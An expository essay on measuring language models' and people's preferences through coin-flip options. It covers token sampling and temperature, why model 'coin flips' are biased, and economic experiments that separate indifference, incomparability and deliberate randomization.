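# Language models' poor randomization and what it means for preference tests that rely on coin flips

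## Incomparable options and the randomness inside a language model

A preference test asks someone to choose between two options and infers from the choice which one they want more. Some tests also let the person leave the choice to chance, and economists have sometimes read that answer as a sign that the person cannot rank the options. Researchers now also ask language models, the programs that generate text in assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to choose between options. Suppose a researcher tells an assistant that it has time for only one of two jobs, and asks whether it would rather translate a bundle of nineteenth-century family letters from Portuguese or find the fault in a program that draws up a hospital's staff rosters. The assistant replies that a coin should decide.

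The reply "a coin should decide" may mean that the model ranks the two jobs exactly equally, or that it has no ranking of them at all. It may also be a polite phrase that the model's training made likely and that reflects nothing about the two jobs. Telling these possibilities apart requires exact definitions of a tie and of a missing ranking, and some account of how a model comes to write those words.

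### Preference, indifference and incomparability

Economists define preference, indifference and incomparability using one relation, "at least as good as", judged from the chooser's point of view. If the letters are at least as good as the rosters, but the rosters are not at least as good as the letters, the chooser prefers the letters, and the reverse holds for the rosters. If each job is at least as good as the other, the chooser is indifferent and considers them exactly equally good. If neither is at least as good as the other, the jobs are incomparable, meaning that the chooser neither prefers one nor considers them equally good.

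Preferences are incomplete when at least one pair of options falls into that last case, and complete otherwise. Standard economic theory usually assumes completeness, often as part of the definition of "rational". Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) point out in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose book founded game theory, already doubted this assumption and thought that allowing incomplete preferences "may even in a way be more realistic".

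A forced pick cannot show whether the assistant prefers one job, finds the two exactly equal or has no ranking, because it will name a job in every case. The usual way to separate indifference from incomparability is sweetening, which means adding a small improvement to one option and asking again. Suppose the letters now come with a glossary of the family's private abbreviations, and that this makes the translation job slightly better for the model. If the model was indifferent, it should now choose the letters and stop asking for a coin, because the letters with the glossary are better than the letters without it, which are exactly as good as the rosters. If the jobs were incomparable, this reasoning fails because the plain letters were never equal to the rosters. The model can then prefer the glossary version to the plain version and still ask for a coin when the alternative is the rosters.

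Philosophers call this the small improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. A slightly better legal career still does not seem better than the musical one. Versions about preferences are older. R. Duncan Luce published one in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

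Philosophers use these terms differently. Some call two items "incommensurable" whenever neither is better and they are not equal, and reserve "incomparable" for items with no positive relation at all. Ruth Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par" in creativity, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. For a test based on choices, it is more practical to use "incomparable" in the wider sense that includes options on a par. Slightly improving one of these options also does not make it better than the other, so they would produce the same answers as options with no positive relation.

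Sweetening proves less than the neat version of the argument suggests. If the chooser still asks for a coin after the glossary is added, that is evidence against indifference, provided that the glossary was an improvement. A researcher can check this by offering the letters with and without it. If the chooser stops asking for a coin, indifference does not follow, because an improvement may also be enough to settle a choice between options that were incomparable before. A version with half the letters already translated might well do so. A long-running objection holds that apparent incomparability is something milder. Some philosophers think that one option is better or the two are equal, but the chooser doesn't know which. Others, including John Broome, think that "better than" is a vague expression, like "bald", and that these are its borderline cases. Sweetening cannot refute either view,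 but it can cast doubt on the simplest explanation for the coin request, that the two jobs were tied.

### How a model produces its reply

The discussion so far treats the assistant as a chooser that states how it ranks the options. But its words come from a mechanical process that already includes a random step.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) compare the draw to rolling a die. The die would have one face for every token, and its weighting would change at every step.

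Temperature is a setting that adjusts the weighting. The software divides every score by the temperature before it converts the scores into probabilities, so that with a score u for each token and a temperature τ,

probability of token i = exp(uᵢ/τ) ÷ the sum of exp(uⱼ/τ) over all tokens j.

In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and four candidates for the next word have the scores 1.2 ("all"), 0.9 ("the"), 0.1 ("your") and −0.5 ("that"). At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. At 0.1, the probability of "all" rises to 0.95. At 10, all four probabilities are between 0.23 and 0.27. A temperature of zero always selects the top-scoring token, which removes the randomness. Researchers cannot always control the temperature. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature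 among the settings that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores.

Many models can also write out reasoning before they answer. When reasoning is off and the model is told to reply with one letter, a single random draw determines the choice. When reasoning is on, the model may first generate hundreds of tokens, each of which changes the probabilities for what follows, so little may be left to chance by the time it answers. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, note that the model may already have picked an option in its reasoning, so the probabilities at the final token describe the model after it has chosen. If the reasoning contains the sentence "the letters sound more interesting", the draw that decided the choice happened somewhere in that sentence.

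Training determines how likely a model is to give each reply. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text. The result is a text predictor, which may continue a question with more questions. Instruction tuning then turns the predictor into an assistant that follows requests. Jurafsky and Martin use the term more narrowly, for training on instructions paired with good responses, and treat the later training on people's preferences between responses as a separate stage. Here the term covers both stages, because both change which replies are likely. They could make "let a coin decide" a common answer to awkward questions. The paper *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that instruction tuning also makes models' picks of numbers less even.

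### Why a random token is not a fair coin

Each token in a language model's output comes from a random draw. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) explains that the drawing step supplies the randomness and the model supplies the probabilities. Asking a model for heads or tails therefore produces a fair flip only if the model gives "heads" and "tails" the same probability.

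If a language model scores "heads" higher than "tails", no finite temperature makes the two equally likely. Suppose the difference is 1.73 and, for simplicity, that no other token is possible. At a temperature of 1, the model picks heads about 85 percent of the time. Doubling the temperature lowers this to about 70 percent, and halving it raises it to about 97 percent. In a real model, a high temperature also gives more probability to thousands of tokens that are neither heads nor tails.

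A language model also draws among tokens rather than options, and tokens do not always correspond one-to-one with options. Gu and colleagues give the example of "move left" and "move right", which begin with the same token, so drawing the first token does not choose between them. Several openings can also lead to the same option. Suppose a reply about the two jobs can begin with "Translating", "Letters" or "Rosters", each with a probability of one third. The first two lead to the translation job, so the model chooses it two times in three even though the draw over tokens is even. The probability of an option is the sum of the probabilities of all complete replies that choose it, and the probability of each reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A fair draw over options requires that sum to be one half for each job, and nothing in the way a model generates text ensures this.

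The same numbers can also be treated as the model's preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that the formula for drawing a token is mathematically identical to a standard economic model of choice, in which each option has a fixed utility plus a random disturbance and the chooser picks the option with the highest total. The scores correspond to the utilities, and temperature sets the size of the disturbance. On this reading, equal scores for the labels "A" and "B" mean that the language model is indifferent between the options behind them.

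This is a useful way to measure preferences if we assume that they exist, but it can't represent incomparability, because any two scores are either equal or one is larger. Buchanan and Foster have a measure that they call completeness, but it is the total probability that the model puts on the labels in the menu. If "A" and "B" each have a probability of 0.4, the measure is 0.8, whether the remaining 0.2 belongs to replies that begin "Flip a coin" or to stray punctuation. An assistant that asks for a coin is therefore counted as having strayed from the menu, whatever the request might mean.

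### Independent calls and distance from a fair draw

Researchers can learn almost nothing about a model's probabilities from a single answer. A model that writes "tails" once may write it half the time or every time. Researchers therefore repeat the question in independent calls, each a new conversation with no memory of the others. They use the share of each answer over many calls to estimate the model's probabilities for that exact prompt.

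Independence makes the task harder for the model. A person who has just called heads three times can call tails next to even things out, and a model that sees its earlier answers can do something similar. In a fresh conversation, the model has no earlier answers to balance, so each call has to be fair by itself. Gu and colleagues point out that the algorithms computers use to generate random-looking numbers carry a stored state from one number to the next, which an isolated call lacks.

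To say how far a set of answers is from the target, researchers often use the total variation distance. This is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. To calculate it, take the difference between the two probabilities for each outcome, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the total. For a coin that lands heads 85 percent of the time, compared with a fair one, that gives

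½ × (|0.85 − 0.50| + |0.15 − 0.50|) = 0.35.

Moving 35 percentage points from heads to tails would make the coin fair. A distance of 0 means that the distributions are identical.

The largest possible distance from an even draw depends on the number of outcomes. A coin that always lands heads is 0.5 from fair, while a model that always answers 42 when it should pick evenly from 1 to 100 is at 0.99. A fair coin will rarely score exactly 0 in a finite sample. Its average distance is about 0.09 over 20 flips and about 0.03 over 200, so a small distance measured from a small number of calls does not prove bias.

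### Asking for a draw, producing one and abiding by it

In the opening case, the assistant has only asked for a coin. Suppose the researcher replies, "Go ahead and flip one." The assistant has already said that heads would mean the letters. It writes "Heads" and then starts on one of the two jobs. Asking for a random draw, producing one and following its result are separate acts, and a model can do any of them while failing at the others.

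A model's request for a coin flip, rather than the flip itself, might be evidence about its preferences. This inference needs care even with people. Nielsen and Rigotti warn that if an experimenter draws at random for subjects who report that they don't know which option they prefer, the answers may reflect a liking for randomization instead of a gap in the ranking. How well the model simulates a coin doesn't matter at this stage. A person can suggest tossing a coin without being able to imitate one, and a model whose simulated flips are badly skewed may still have asked for a draw because it had no ranking of the two jobs.

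A language model can produce random choices even when nobody has asked for a draw, because its tokens are drawn according to probabilities. Suppose the assistant picks the letters in 60 of 100 independent calls. This variation is no evidence that it deliberately randomized, meaning that it chose to let chance decide, because the software that draws tokens would make its choices vary anyway. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) makes a related distinction for games in which a player should be unpredictable, between selecting the wrong mix of actions and selecting a good mix but failing to carry it out.

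The last step is abiding by the result, which is easy to overlook because people usually do it. A model may write "Heads" and then start on the rosters anyway, or propose the best of three. When Foster gives models a tool that returns random numbers, the instructions state that the model's final answer, not the tool's result, counts as the decision, so a model can obtain a random draw and ignore it.

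In an ordinary conversation, a model might write, "I'll flip a coin. Heads, so I'll take the letters." The model has no coin, and it samples the word "Heads" with a probability that depends on everything already in the conversation, including the descriptions of the two jobs and any reasoning about them. If heads stood for the letters and had a probability of 0.85, the model would choose the letters 85 percent of the time. The record would look the same whether the model had a habit of writing "heads" or leaned towards the letters.

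## How people are tested for deliberate randomization

People also change their answers when asked the same question twice. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee documented this for choices between gambles in 1951. In classic experiments of this kind, the experimenter repeats a question after asking others, without announcing that it will return. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, report that almost all subjects then change their answer at least once.

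Such a record could mean that a person's preferences shift from one moment to the next, or that they stay fixed while the person makes mistakes. In 1985 the economist Mark Machina suggested that people may also want a mixture of the two options and vary their answers to get it. Only this last explanation counts as deliberate randomization. To isolate it, economists have shown subjects openly that they can randomize, by repeating a question in plain view, offering a coin flip as an extra option, or letting subjects set the odds.

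### Repeating a question openly

The experimenter shows the subject two options, explains that the same question will be asked several times in a row, and records each answer. The experimenter then picks one of the answers at random, and the subject receives the option chosen in that answer. A subject who knows this can create a lottery between the options by varying the answers. Choosing option A in k of n answers gives a k/n chance of receiving it, so choosing each option once in two answers is equivalent to flipping a coin. Three answers can give a chance of one third or two thirds, but not one half.

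In this design, the subject has to vary their choices but can simply alternate between the options, because the experimenter's draw supplies the randomness. But alternating requires remembering earlier choices, which a language model can't do across independent calls.

Two teams developed the design independently. In the experiment that Agranov and Ortoleva published in 2017, some questions were repeated after a gap, as in the classic studies. Others were asked three times in a row, and subjects were told about the repetition beforehand, as Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) recount in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*. Even then, 71 percent of subjects gave different answers to the same question, and the announcement makes poor memory and changing tastes unlikely explanations. These subjects were also more likely than the others to vary their answers when the repetitions were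 far apart.

Subjects varied their answers almost exclusively on hard questions, where neither option was clearly better. Agranov and Ortoleva found that differences in estimated value did little to predict which questions produced variation, which is evidence against the idea that small slips were tipping the answer between options close in value. Subjects also thought for a long time when a question first appeared and hardly at all when it came back, as if carrying out a plan. People who simply repeat their earlier answer would be quick too, so the timing is informative only in combination with the changed answers. When asked why they had varied, most subjects gave reasons that amounted to not being sure what to choose.

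In *Flipping a Coin*, a 2014 working paper published in a journal in 2018, Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker had students choose twice between two vouchers from different shops. A draw decided which choice counted. Twenty-eight percent of the students picked one voucher and then the other. Across treatments, the share who switched ranged from 15 to 40 percent.

The gap between 71 and 28 percent is a poor measure of how much more one group liked randomizing, because Agranov and Ortoleva's subjects had more chances to vary their answers. They faced several questions and answered each three times. Even on a single question, someone who mentally flipped a coin for each answer would give mismatched answers half the time if asked twice and three quarters of the time if asked three times.

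Dwenger and colleagues also found the pattern outside the laboratory. Applicants to some German university courses had to submit several rankings of universities to a central clearinghouse, knowing that any of the rankings might determine their place. By the researchers' most conservative count, 14 percent submitted rankings that contradicted each other. This count excludes applicants who may have had strategic reasons to do so. At least a fifth of the 14 percent ended up at a university they liked less than one they would have got by ranking consistently. The admission rules were complicated, and the researchers concede that mistaken beliefs about them could explain some of the contradictions, so they ran the voucher experiments, whose rules are hard to misunderstand.

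Agranov, Paul Healy and Kirby Nielsen later lengthened the series to twenty answers, one of which counted. Some subjects mixed their answers in every kind of problem, including strategic games, while others gave the same answer all twenty times. In another version, subjects learned after each answer whether it was the one that counted. They then mixed much less in problems where one option was plainly better, which suggests that some of that mixing came from confusion. Mixing in the other problems did not change significantly.

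### Offering a coin as an extra option

A coin option lets subjects choose a random draw between the two original options, so they can randomize without varying their answers. When Dwenger and colleagues added this option to the voucher choice at no charge, 53 percent of subjects took it. That was more than the share who randomized in a comparison group, where subjects could get the same odds only by answering twice. Some people seem willing to let a device randomize for them but unwilling to do it themselves by splitting their answers.

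The weakness of a free coin is that it costs nothing to someone who is exactly indifferent. The vouchers make this a real concern, because the authors deliberately chose ones of similar value. Charging for the coin deals with the problem. Under expected utility, the standard economic theory of choice under risk, a person values a lottery at the average value of its possible results, weighted by their chances. If U(A) and U(B) are the values of the two options and p is the chance of getting A, the lottery is worth

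p × U(A) + (1 − p) × U(B).

The expected utility of a coin flip between A and B can never exceed the larger of U(A) and U(B). Someone who follows expected utility theory may therefore accept a free coin flip when the options are tied, but will never pay for one. In Agranov and Ortoleva's 2017 experiment, 29 percent of subjects paid. The difference between 53 and 29 percent does not measure the effect of the price, because the experiments also used different options and subjects.

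Shi and colleagues instead charged 175 students at a Chinese university ¥0.10 (less than two US cents) to choose an option themselves and made the random draw free. The researchers argue that when choosing is also free, experiments undercount randomizers, because people can flip a coin in their heads and report the result as a choice. Charging for choices gives these people a reason to use the random draw. Of the subjects, 77.7 percent took the random draw at least once, and 64.6 percent took it at least twice within one of the four tasks.

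This version no longer screens out people who are indifferent or have only a slight preference. Choosing the better option instead of the coin gains half the difference in value between the two options, so it is worth the ¥0.10 charge only if the difference exceeds ¥0.20. Someone who knows exactly how much a bet is worth to them should therefore take the coin whenever the alternative is a sum within about ¥0.20 of that amount, a band ¥0.40 wide. The bands that Shi and colleagues measured averaged ¥1.35 for a 70 percent chance of ¥24 and ¥4.74 for a 25 percent chance of ¥80, so the charge explains only a small part of their width.

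### Letting the subject set the odds

A coin flip has fixed odds. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva let subjects choose the odds, to find out how wide a range of values people want to randomize over.

They started from the multiple price list, a common tool for measuring what a bet is worth to someone. Each row offers a choice between the same bet on the left, say an even chance of $20 or nothing, and a sum of money on the right that grows from row to row. A subject who takes the bet over $8 but takes $8.50 over the bet values it between those two amounts.

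In the modified list, the subject instead enters a whole number from 0 to 10 in each row. Each point adds ten percentage points to the chance of getting the bet, which is the left-hand option. Entering 10 guarantees the bet, 0 guarantees the money, and 3 gives a 30 percent chance of the bet and a 70 percent chance of the money. At the end, the computer picks one row for payment and runs the lottery the subject specified there. If the lottery selects the bet, the computer then plays the bet.

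Under expected utility, unless the two options have exactly the same value, the formula above is highest when p is 1 or 0, so the subject should enter 10 or 0. Since the money grows from row to row while the bet stays the same, the options can tie in at most one row. Agranov and Ortoleva therefore say that a subject has a range only if the subject enters numbers from 1 to 9 in more than one row. The range runs from the smallest to the largest amount of money at which the subject entered such a number.

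The experiment involved 165 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine. The authors analysed the 148 who never chose a plainly worse option in any of the ten main questions. Three of these questions used the dial:

| Left-hand option, the same in every row | Right-hand option, with x growing from row to row | Subjects with a range | Average range among those subjects | Average number of rows with a mixture |
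|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of $20 or nothing | $x for sure, from $0 to $20 | 72% | $5.30 to $11.90 | 9.3 of 19 |
| $18 for sure | Even chance of $x or nothing, from $18 to $54 | 74% | $28.40 to $44.70 | 12.7 of 23 |
| Even chance of $22 or nothing | Even chance of $x or $4, from $14 to $22 | 64% | $15.10 to $19.40 | 8.6 of 17 |

The average range of $5.30 to $11.90 covers only the 106 of 148 people who had a range in that question. Among them, the top of the range was on average more than twice the bottom. Fifty-five percent of the full sample had a range in all three dial questions, and 21 percent had none in any. The 21 percent includes people who entered an intermediate number in only one row of a question, since a single such entry could reflect a tie.

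A mixture of nine to one is close to a decision, so a second, stricter measure counts only the rows in which a subject gave both options at least a 40 percent chance. By this measure, 53 percent of subjects still had a range in the $20 question, which ran from $8.30 to $10.90 on average. Twenty-eight percent had no such range in any of the three questions.

About half of the subjects filled in ordinary versions of the same three lists before they saw the dial, and 14 percent of this group never had a range, compared with 28 percent of those who saw the dial first. The ranges were similar in size in both groups.

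Careless or noisy answers could also produce ranges, but Agranov and Ortoleva point out that the numbers generally fell in an orderly way as the money grew. Row-by-row noise would have made them jump about. Noise should also fade as one option becomes clearly better, but subjects mixed the options over wide spans of money. Paul Feldman and John Rehbeck, who gave subjects similar freedom to choose the odds, added a verification step to encourage careful thought. Ninety-five percent of their subjects still randomized at least once, and about 45 percent of all choices were mixtures.

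The dial itself may have led people to choose its middle settings, and this is harder to rule out. The paper argues that anyone without a real wish to randomize would have given up a non-trivial payoff by choosing such large ranges. The sums look small, though. Suppose someone values the $20 bet at $8.50 and enters 5 in all eleven rows from $6 to $11.50. If all those rows paid out, this would cost $8 in total compared with always choosing the better option. But the computer paid for only one of the twelve questions, and for one of the nineteen rows in it, so the expected loss is $8 ÷ 228, or about 3.5 cents. Subjects who treat each row as if it were the one that counts, as experimenters hope they do, will feel a larger loss, but the incentive against randomizing idly was still weak.

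At the end, the experimenters asked subjects whether they had ever entered a number other than 0 or 10, and why. Of the 92 who said yes, 56 said they wanted to randomize, for example because they "wanted to have a chance at both options", and 11 wanted the computer to decide. Only 7 mentioned indifference. Many of these answers restate the behaviour more than they explain it, but they suggest that people knew they were randomizing.

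Many subjects mixed their choices only when a computer did the mixing for them. In the ordinary lists, some subjects went back and forth, for instance taking the money at $7, the bet at $8 and the money again at $9. Experimenters usually treat such answers as errors, but they could be randomization that the subject carries out unaided. Of the 51 subjects who did this at least once, 45 also had a range on the dial. Another 72, almost half the sample, had a range on the dial but never went back and forth in an ordinary list, where they would have had to do the mixing themselves. The standard theory predicts that subjects will neither go back and forth nor have a range, and only 25 of the 148 fit that prediction.

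### How wording and subject matter change the answers

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (2015), an early version of a 2019 article, Cettolin and Riedl gave subjects 21 rows of choices between two urns. In each row, subjects could instead take an even lottery between the urns, labelled "I am indifferent between the two urns". Each urn held 100 red and black balls, and drawing a ball of the subject's chosen colour paid €15. Subjects knew the mix of colours in one urn, which changed from row to row, but not the mix in the other. As with the price lists, indifference can explain taking the lottery in one row at most.

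After subjects who had made plainly worse choices were excluded, 35 of 55 remained. Of these, 48 percent chose the even gamble in at least two rows, 29 percent chose it once and 23 percent never did. The often-quoted figure of about half therefore counts only people who chose the gamble repeatedly; about three quarters chose it at least once. When a sure payment of €7.50 replaced the urn of unknown composition, 90 percent of a new group chose the gamble at most once. The wording had barely changed, so the difference must come mostly from what people were choosing between.

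Other experiments have found similar results. Alvaro Sandroni, Sandra Ludwig and Philipp Kircher let people choose between €7.50 for themselves alone, €5 each for themselves and another person, and a coin flip between the two. About a third chose the flip. When the choice was between money and a mug for themselves, only 6 percent chose the flip. Agranov and Ortoleva also mention early results in which the people who liked to randomize over gains disliked randomizing over losses.

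Wording also seems to matter. In 2020 Yudistira Permana published an experiment using price lists with a middle answer, "I am not sure what to choose", which gave the subject an even draw between the two options. Subjects chose it less than 10 percent of the time. That is a share of answers, while most of the figures above are shares of people. In the $20 question with the dial, 72 percent of subjects mixed in about half the rows, or roughly 35 percent of all answers. People may be reluctant to say they are unsure, even when saying so gets them the same lottery that others accept under a different name.

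The label on Cettolin and Riedl's lottery may have had a similar effect. In their version with a sure payment, 10 percent of subjects took the even lottery more than once. On the dial, with a similar choice between a bet and sure money, 37 percent entered exactly 5 in more than one row. An entry of 5 is the same even lottery, so the freedom to set uneven odds cannot explain the difference. The label might explain it, but the experiments also used different bets and different groups of students.

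## When choosing a lottery is evidence of incomparability

Suppose someone who could have had A or B takes a coin flip between them. To conclude that this person cannot rank the two, an economist needs an argument like this:

1. The subject chose a lottery between A and B, although each was available outright.
2. The subject meant to leave the matter to chance, and did not take the lottery through error or a passing change of mind.
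3. The subject was not exactly indifferent between A and B.
4. A subject who preferred one of the options would have taken it instead of the lottery.
5. The subject therefore neither preferred one option nor was indifferent, so A and B were incomparable.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, because preference, indifference and incomparability are the only possibilities. Experimenters can see whether someone chose the lottery, and a good design can rule out indifference. Most of the dispute is about whether people who prefer one option would turn the lottery down.

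### Why a preference should rule out the coin

Under expected utility, a lottery is never better than both of its prizes, because its value is a weighted average of theirs. If A is worth 8 to someone and B is worth 6, a fair coin flip between them is worth 7, and raising the chance of A only brings the value closer to 8.

The averaging assumes independence, which means that if someone prefers A to B, replacing B with A in any lottery makes the lottery better for them. Owning A is like a coin flip that gives A on both heads and tails. Replacing A with B on tails makes that flip worse, so a flip between A and B is worse than A. Qiu and Ong (2017), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, use this step and then show that several theories without the independence assumption give the same answer when the prizes are certain. In prospect theory, for example, people may exaggerate or play down probabilities,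 but as long as a higher chance of A still counts for more than a lower one, they prefer A for certain to the flip.

Wanting the coin flip more than either prize violates expected utility. Agranov and Ortoleva point out that it also violates betweenness, a weaker requirement that the value of a mixture lie between the values of its parts.

### Ruling out a tie

As *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) notes, someone who is exactly indifferent does not care which option they get, or whether chance or another person picks it.

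Indifference can explain choosing the lottery in at most one row of a price list, because the bet can tie with only one sum of money. If it tied with both $8 and $9, the two sums would be equally good, but the subject prefers $9. A subject who takes the lottery in ten rows therefore needs another reason in at least nine of them. The list is a series of sweetenings, since each row adds a little money to the same side. People who ignore small differences might randomize in a few neighbouring rows, but the average range that Agranov and Ortoleva found for the $20 bet is too wide to explain that way.

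Charging for the lottery also rules out a tie, because someone who values two options equally has no reason to pay to mix them. Qiu and Ong used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of €20 and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Their 100 subjects first made plain choices. They could then set odds instead, such as a 40 percent chance of accepting an unequal offer, and say how much they would pay, up to €2, to replace their plain choice with this mixture. More than 90 percent of subjects mixed at least once. Subjects were willing to pay for their mixtures, and they offered more when the odds were closer to even.

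### Two criteria and a coin

The player who receives an unfair offer wants both money and fair treatment. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes the dominant way of representing such conflicts, which is to give a person several utility functions instead of one. In the usual version, the person prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher.

Suppose a person judges A and B by two criteria. A scores 10 and 2, and B scores 2 and 10. A is better on the first criterion and worse on the second, so the two are incomparable. An even lottery between them scores the average on each criterion, 6 and 6. The lottery is also incomparable with both options, because it scores four points lower than A on the first criterion and four points higher on the second, and the reverse is true for B.

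This would hold with other numbers too, because the lottery lies halfway between A and B on each criterion. If B is better than A on some criteria and worse on others, so is the lottery.

Someone who finds A and B incomparable may therefore reasonably choose A, B or the lottery, since none of the three is better than another. They might never ask for a coin flip, so a subject who always picks A or B has not shown that their ranking is complete.

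What the person does when forced to choose depends on a completion rule. Four simple rules give different answers here:

| Option | Scores | Worst score | Best score | Sum of scores | Largest shortfall from the best available score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 2 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| B | 2 and 10 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Even lottery | 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 4 |

A cautious person who looks only at the worst score finds the coin strictly best and would pay for it. This remains true if A is sweetened by raising both its scores by one, because A's worst score is then 3 and the coin's is 6.5. A person who looks only at the best score finds the coin strictly worst. Adding up the original scores gives all three options the same total.

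The lottery scores 6 and 6 only until the coin lands. After that, the person holds either A or B, with a worst score of 2, so applying the cautious rule again would mean another flip.

### People who can rank the options and still want the coin

Machina's idea is that people may want a mixture, and they can do so while having a complete ranking of all lotteries, in which some mixtures rank above both of their prizes. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) develops this idea into a general theory in which people randomize to reach the lottery they like best. In one version, cautious expected utility, a person has several utility functions. Each function gives a sure sum that would be as good as the lottery, and the person values the lottery at the lowest of these sums.

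This is the worst-score rule again, now treated as the person's actual ranking. In the sweetened example, A is worth 3, B is worth 2 and the coin is worth 6.5. The person prefers A to B, has no gap in their ranking, and still wants the coin. This contradicts the claim that anyone with a preference would refuse the lottery. Agranov and Ortoleva note that theorists have derived cautious expected utility both from complete preferences and as a completion of incomplete ones. We therefore can't tell from someone's choice of the coin whether their preferences are complete.

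The theory does differ from explanations based on noise. In standard models of noisy choice, adding an option to a menu never makes people more likely to choose an existing one. Deliberate randomizers can break this rule. Suppose a cautious person chooses between A, with scores of 10 and 2, and C, with scores of 4 and 4. Any chance of A lowers the worst score below 4, so the person always takes C. When B is also available, an even lottery between A and B has a worst score of 6, so the person now takes A half the time.

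People may also choose a coin because they dislike finding out that they gave up something better. In the last column of the table, A and B each fall eight points short on one criterion, while the coin never falls more than four points short. Regret can serve as a completion rule for someone who has no ranking, but it can also lead someone who has one to choose the coin.

### Mixing as a habit

*Stable Randomization* (Agranov, Healy and Nielsen) found that people mixed their choices even when they could easily rank the options. The experimenters filled a bingo cage with twenty numbered balls and offered subjects two bets. In one question, the better bet paid $25 if any of sixteen balls came up and $5 otherwise, while the worse bet paid $25 only if one of the other four came up. Subjects chose twenty times on one screen, knowing that only one choice would count.

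Choosing the worse bet even once can only lower the chance of winning $25. Yet 64 percent of the 84 subjects mixed their choices, picking neither bet more than 17 times, in at least one of the six questions where one bet was better. When another group faced each question only once, between 91 and 99 percent took the better bet. People evidently know which bet is better, so incomparability cannot explain the mixing.

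Mixing was also a stable personal trait, as 52 percent of subjects mixed in all four kinds of problem and 17 percent mixed in none. In an online version, subjects read a sentence in red saying that making the same choice all twenty times would help the researchers, but this had no detectable effect.

Some mixing seems to be a mistake. When subjects learned after each choice whether it was the one that counted, the share who mixed between a better and a worse bet fell from 64 to 41 percent, but mixing between a risky bet and a sure $15 did not fall significantly. This gives some support for treating the choice of a lottery as a sign that the subject found it hard to choose, but only when neither option is plainly better and the design discourages careless mixing.

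Agranov and colleagues also tested a theory of regret in which each additional wrong answer hurts more than the last. It predicts that people will mix between the better and the worse bet when one ball settles all twenty choices, because mixing avoids being wrong twenty times, but not when each choice has its own ball. Subjects mixed about equally often in both cases. Cautious expected utility also fails to explain the mixing, since under that theory people never choose a plainly worse bet. The model that fits best adds a bonus for mixing, and the researchers concede that this gives no deeper reason for the behaviour.

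The results come from repeated answers, so they may overstate how often people would choose a single explicit coin flip between a good option and a bad one. The worse bet could also win when the better bet lost. Agranov and Ortoleva's 2017 experiment found no mixing when one option paid at least as much as the other in every outcome.

### Giving people their own mixture back

*Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) separates some of these explanations by offering subjects the lotteries they built. A subject first sees two gambles and sets the odds between them. The subject then sets the odds between one of the original gambles and the resulting mixture.

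A person who built the mixture because they liked it best should now put all the weight on it. Someone with an ordinary preference who applies it with noise should favor the same gamble both times. If they gave gamble A 70 percent of the weight at first, they probably prefer A, and should also prefer A to a mixture that contains some of the other gamble. People who don't know what they prefer could skip a question and receive an undisclosed mixture, and Adeney expected them to skip the related question too.

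Adeney recruited 900 people online and divided them equally among three versions. In the basic version, where subjects set the odds with a slider, they skipped 8.7 percent of the questions in the first part. About half of the remaining answers put all the weight on one gamble. When subjects did mix and later answered the related question, the results were as follows:

| Explanation | What counts as consistent | Share of answers | Share expected from random slider settings |
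|---|---|---|---|
| A taste for the mixture itself | At least 90 percent of the weight on the returning mixture | 14.8% | 18.2% |
| An ordinary preference with noise | Leaning the same way in both parts | 75.7% | 59.6% |
| Neither | Any other pair of answers | 20.2% | 32.3% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some answers fit both explanations. Adeney concludes that noisy preferences are the main cause of mixing and that a taste for mixtures is rare.

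The evidence against a taste for mixtures is the stronger of the two findings, although it depends on subjects recognizing their own mixtures. When subjects were told in another version that a lottery from the first part would return, the share consistent with such a taste rose to 23.7 percent, more than random settings would produce. The low share in the basic version is also evidence against cautious completion of incomplete preferences. In the two-criterion example, a cautious person offered A or their own even lottery would take the lottery, as would someone whose complete ranking puts the lottery first.

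The 75.7 percent figure overstates the case for noise, especially for coin flips. Adeney counts an even split as consistent with noise whatever the subject does next, and even splits in the first part make up about 40 percent of the answers that passed. An even split shows no underlying preference, and a person with no ranking could easily have produced it. Subjects who split the odds evenly showed little liking for the coin, however. Adeney's percentages imply that they put at least 90 percent of the weight on the returning mixture only about 12 percent of the time.

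Adeney found little evidence that people could not rank the gambles. Subjects who skipped a question in the first part still answered the related question 76 percent of the time. But Adeney regards the amount of skipping as a likely lower bound on incomparability, because people tend to prefer answering to skipping and may dislike receiving an unknown lottery.

### Asking people directly

People can choose a lottery for many reasons, so an experimenter can instead let them say that they have no ranking. Nielsen and Rigotti gave 501 people fifty comparisons between gambles, with four possible answers: the first gamble ranks higher, the second ranks higher, they rank exactly the same, or "I don't know how I rank" them.

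It is hard to pay someone who answers "I don't know", because drawing one of the gambles at random would make that answer equivalent to choosing the lottery. Nielsen and Rigotti instead told subjects that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their answers and then choose a gamble for them in a question they had never seen. The algorithm ignored every "I don't know", so the experimenters never had to settle a comparison the subject had left open.

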